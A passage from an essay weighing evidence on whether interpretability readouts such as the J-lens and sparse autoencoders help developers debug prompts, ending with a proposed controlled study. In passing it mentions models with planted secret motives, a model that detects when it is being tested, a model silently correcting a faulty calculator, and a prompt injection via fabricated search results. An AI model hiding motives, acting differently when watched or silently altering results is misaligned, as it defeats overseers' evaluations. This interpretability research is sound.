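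In the other transcript, the model answered an English message in Russian. One claim was that the model had represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka". The J-lens listed nothing Russian at the positions before that word, so the agent rejected the claim. The averages were 6.0 and 9.9.

The comparison favours the autoencoder because the right answers came from the autoencoder's own earlier findings. In principle, the J-lens could have been right where the two disagreed. The Russian case makes this less likely, since the model still answered in Russian after Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

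A more important gap for a developer is that no version of the agent worked from the transcripts alone, without a readout. The scores therefore suggest which readout to choose, but they don't show that any readout helped.

### Predicting what an edit will do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, supply that missing baseline, on a task much closer to debugging prompts. They began with odd behaviour that occurs naturally. For example, the open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain some code containing this function:

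`randomNum(max, min)` returns `floor(random() * max) + min`

The function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when its inputs are 10 and 2. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies, apparently because it relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic. When an investigating agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 replies.

The researchers collected many such edits, including plausible ones that made little difference. They asked a second agent to read the original transcript and predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

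None of the three tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, using a tool changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same on a second target model and with predicting agents from three companies. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help.

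Some of the tools' outputs revealed a memorized association that led the agent to the right prediction, but about as many omitted the relevant fact or misled the agent. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never connected the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time. A developer looking at the code example might find "maximum" and "range" in a readout, but both ideas are already in the example, and the readout wouldn't show that renaming the inputs fixes the error.

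Such tools do better at finding planted behaviour, possibly because a secret motive appears in the model's activations but nowhere in the prompt, so it stands out. An ordinary prompt failure usually comes from something in the prompt, which the developer can already read.

This is the strongest evidence against using readouts to debug prompts, but it has limits. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test the J-lens, and different tools can give different results. Donnelly and colleagues tried both the J-lens and an activation oracle on their model that marks prompts it takes to be tests. On real conversations, the oracle had an AUROC of only 0.562, compared with 0.821 for the J-lens's best scoring method. The predicting agents also couldn't change activations or run edits, whereas a developer can do both. A readout might still help a developer find an edit worth trying, even if it can't predict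 the edit's effect.

### Having an idea and checking it

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, thinks the J-lens is most useful for suggesting ideas. Nanda would run it early in an investigation and treat an unexpected word as some, but not conclusive, evidence that something is going on. Confirming the idea requires other methods, although several unreliable methods can support one another if they agree. Nanda wouldn't be surprised if the J-lens failed to help in any given investigation, but adds that almost no existing interpretability technique can be relied on to help in any given investigation.

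Karvonen and colleagues doubt that a lack of hypotheses is what limits debugging. They took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some strange behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models whose training data predated the publication. Each model made five guesses at the cause, and the researchers repeated this ten times. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. In the case of a model that silently corrected a faulty calculator, both Claude models guessed the cause first in all ten attempts.

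All four behaviours also appear in the J-lens test with 18 claims, so an agent might have got some of those claims right from the transcripts alone. But the researchers already knew each cause when they wrote the descriptions, and the wording may have hinted at it. Four cases are also too few to show that readouts never suggest something new. Nanda, for example, hadn't thought of a prompt injection when first reading the transcript with the fabricated search results.

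For most prompt failures, though, Karvonen and colleagues are probably right. A capable model can list ten plausible causes in a few seconds, and the slow part is finding the real one. Readouts would save more time if they could rule out the other nine, but the three tools didn't help on a similar task.

### Simpler methods often do as well

Sparse autoencoders once looked like the most promising way to read activations, but their record on practical tasks is a reason to be cautious about newer tools. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, especially prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which are cheaper and easier to build. The team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and has since turned towards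 methods it can judge by their results on practical tasks.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same. Sparse autoencoders initially seemed good at spotting misleading correlations and badly labelled data, but simple methods achieved similar results. This is easy to miss when a demonstration shows a tool finding a real fault but doesn't test whether searching the data would also find it.

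*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examined 300 prompts in which GPT-2 had to work out who receives an object, as when Mary and John are together and John gives away some keys. One sparse autoencoder feature differed between failures and successes by 2.93 standard deviations, a very large gap. But deleting the feature didn't restore the model's accuracy, and a probe on the raw activations predicted failures just as well. When the study repeated the analysis with new random seeds, a different feature ranked first.

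Changing the word for the object did alter the model's accuracy by more than 80 percentage points. A developer could have discovered that by trying a few other objects, without reading any activations.

### Trusting readouts too much

People may also rely too heavily on readouts. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, which found that practitioners trusted the output of explanation tools too much and applied it to questions the tools couldn't answer. In another study they cite, non-experts shown heatmaps of a model's input assumed that the highlighted parts had caused the output, even where the model didn't rely on them. Some studies, however, find that explanations bring people's trust closer to what a model deserves.

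These studies mostly concern scores for parts of the input, not lists of words from activations. Developers may be more tempted to trust word lists because they look so much like thoughts. A developer who sees "software" next to a message about a bug is likely to feel that no further checking is needed.

That feeling can make a fairly accurate tool harmful. Suppose a readout points to the right cause 60% of the time and saves 20 minutes when it does. When it points to the wrong cause, the developer spends 40 minutes on a theory that leads nowhere. The average effect is

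$$0.6 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 40 = -4 \text{ minutes}$$

so the developer would be slightly better off without it. If a quick test exposed a wrong theory in ten minutes, the readout would save eight minutes on average instead. The figures are invented, but they show that the value of a readout depends heavily on how soon the developer tests it.

### What a developer can do without readouts

The most direct alternative to reading activations is to vary the prompt and see what changes. Karvonen and colleagues automated this by having Claude Opus 4.6 test about 10 to 15 edits per investigation, with 30 replies to each. An investigation cost roughly one to two dollars, excluding the cost of running the model under study, and a cheaper model also worked as the investigator for less than a tenth of that. The method works on closed models, and each result is itself evidence about what the edit does.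 The explanation can still be partly wrong, for instance if an edit changes two things at once.

The developer can also read the model's reasoning if the model writes it out. Nanda considers written reasoning extremely useful for monitoring, because models need the extra steps for their hardest tasks, and sees the J-lens as a complement and a backup. But Karvonen and colleagues found many behaviours in models that reason before answering that were hard to explain even with the reasoning in view. The activation tools didn't improve predictions for these models either.

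A developer can also ask the model why it did something, but might as well show the transcript to a stronger model and ask that. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the results of edits to its own prompts, and it became much better at predicting the effects of new edits. A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, so Qwen seems to have had no special insight into itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, so its answer may not describe what it had worked out at the time.

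An evaluation set, a collection of test cases with known answers, measures whether a change worked, though it doesn't suggest what to change. Readouts are at a disadvantage in prompt debugging because a developer who uses one to find an edit still has to test the edit on an evaluation set, and often that test alone would have been enough.

There are fewer alternatives to readouts when no such test exists. For example, editing the prompt can't clearly show whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues point out that interpretability tools are most needed in cases like this, where their results are also hardest to verify.

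### The experiment nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no controlled study of whether readouts help people or agents repair prompts. The practitioner who had Claude Code fix a small model's prompts using J-lens readouts came close, but didn't run the same agent without the readouts. A controlled study would be fairly simple to do.

A test of whether inspection helps would start with real prompts that fail reproducibly on an open model. The researchers should choose the prompts without looking at any readouts of the model's activations, since otherwise they might pick cases where the method happens to work. Each prompt would need some test cases that the people repairing it can see and a larger set hidden from them.

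Repairers would then work under one of three conditions, all with the same limits on time and computation. The first group would use the ordinary methods: editing the prompt, reading any written reasoning, questioning the model and running the visible tests. The second would also get J-lens readouts. The third would get the ordinary methods plus decoy readouts, taken from a different prompt for a similar task. If the decoys helped as much as the real readouts, the benefit would come from having a list of words to think about, not from information in the activations.

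People can't repair the same prompt twice without remembering the first attempt, so each person would work on different prompts in different conditions. Agents can start again with no memory of the first attempt.

The main result would be the number of hidden cases that the edit fixes, minus the number that it breaks. For a rough idea of the size required, suppose that a repair counts as successful if it fixes most of the hidden failures and breaks almost nothing. If ordinary methods succeed with probability $p_1$ and readouts raise this to $p_2$, each group needs about

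$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. An improvement from 50% to 70% would require about 90 attempts per group, and one from 50% to 60% would require about 384. The formula treats attempts as independent, so repeated attempts at the same prompt would count for somewhat less.

The larger version, with three groups, would take about 1,150 attempts. People would need about 575 hours to complete them at half an hour per attempt. Agents would cost roughly $1,200 to $2,300, plus the cost of running the open model, if each attempt cost the one or two dollars that Karvonen and colleagues paid per investigation. A smaller trial with people could follow, since people and agents may differ in how readily they trust a persuasive word list.

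The researchers should also report results separately for each kind of fault. Readouts might help with ambiguous wording but waste time on arithmetic, where the J-lens replicated poorly. Running the repaired prompts on a closed model would show whether any gain carries over to the kind of system many developers use.
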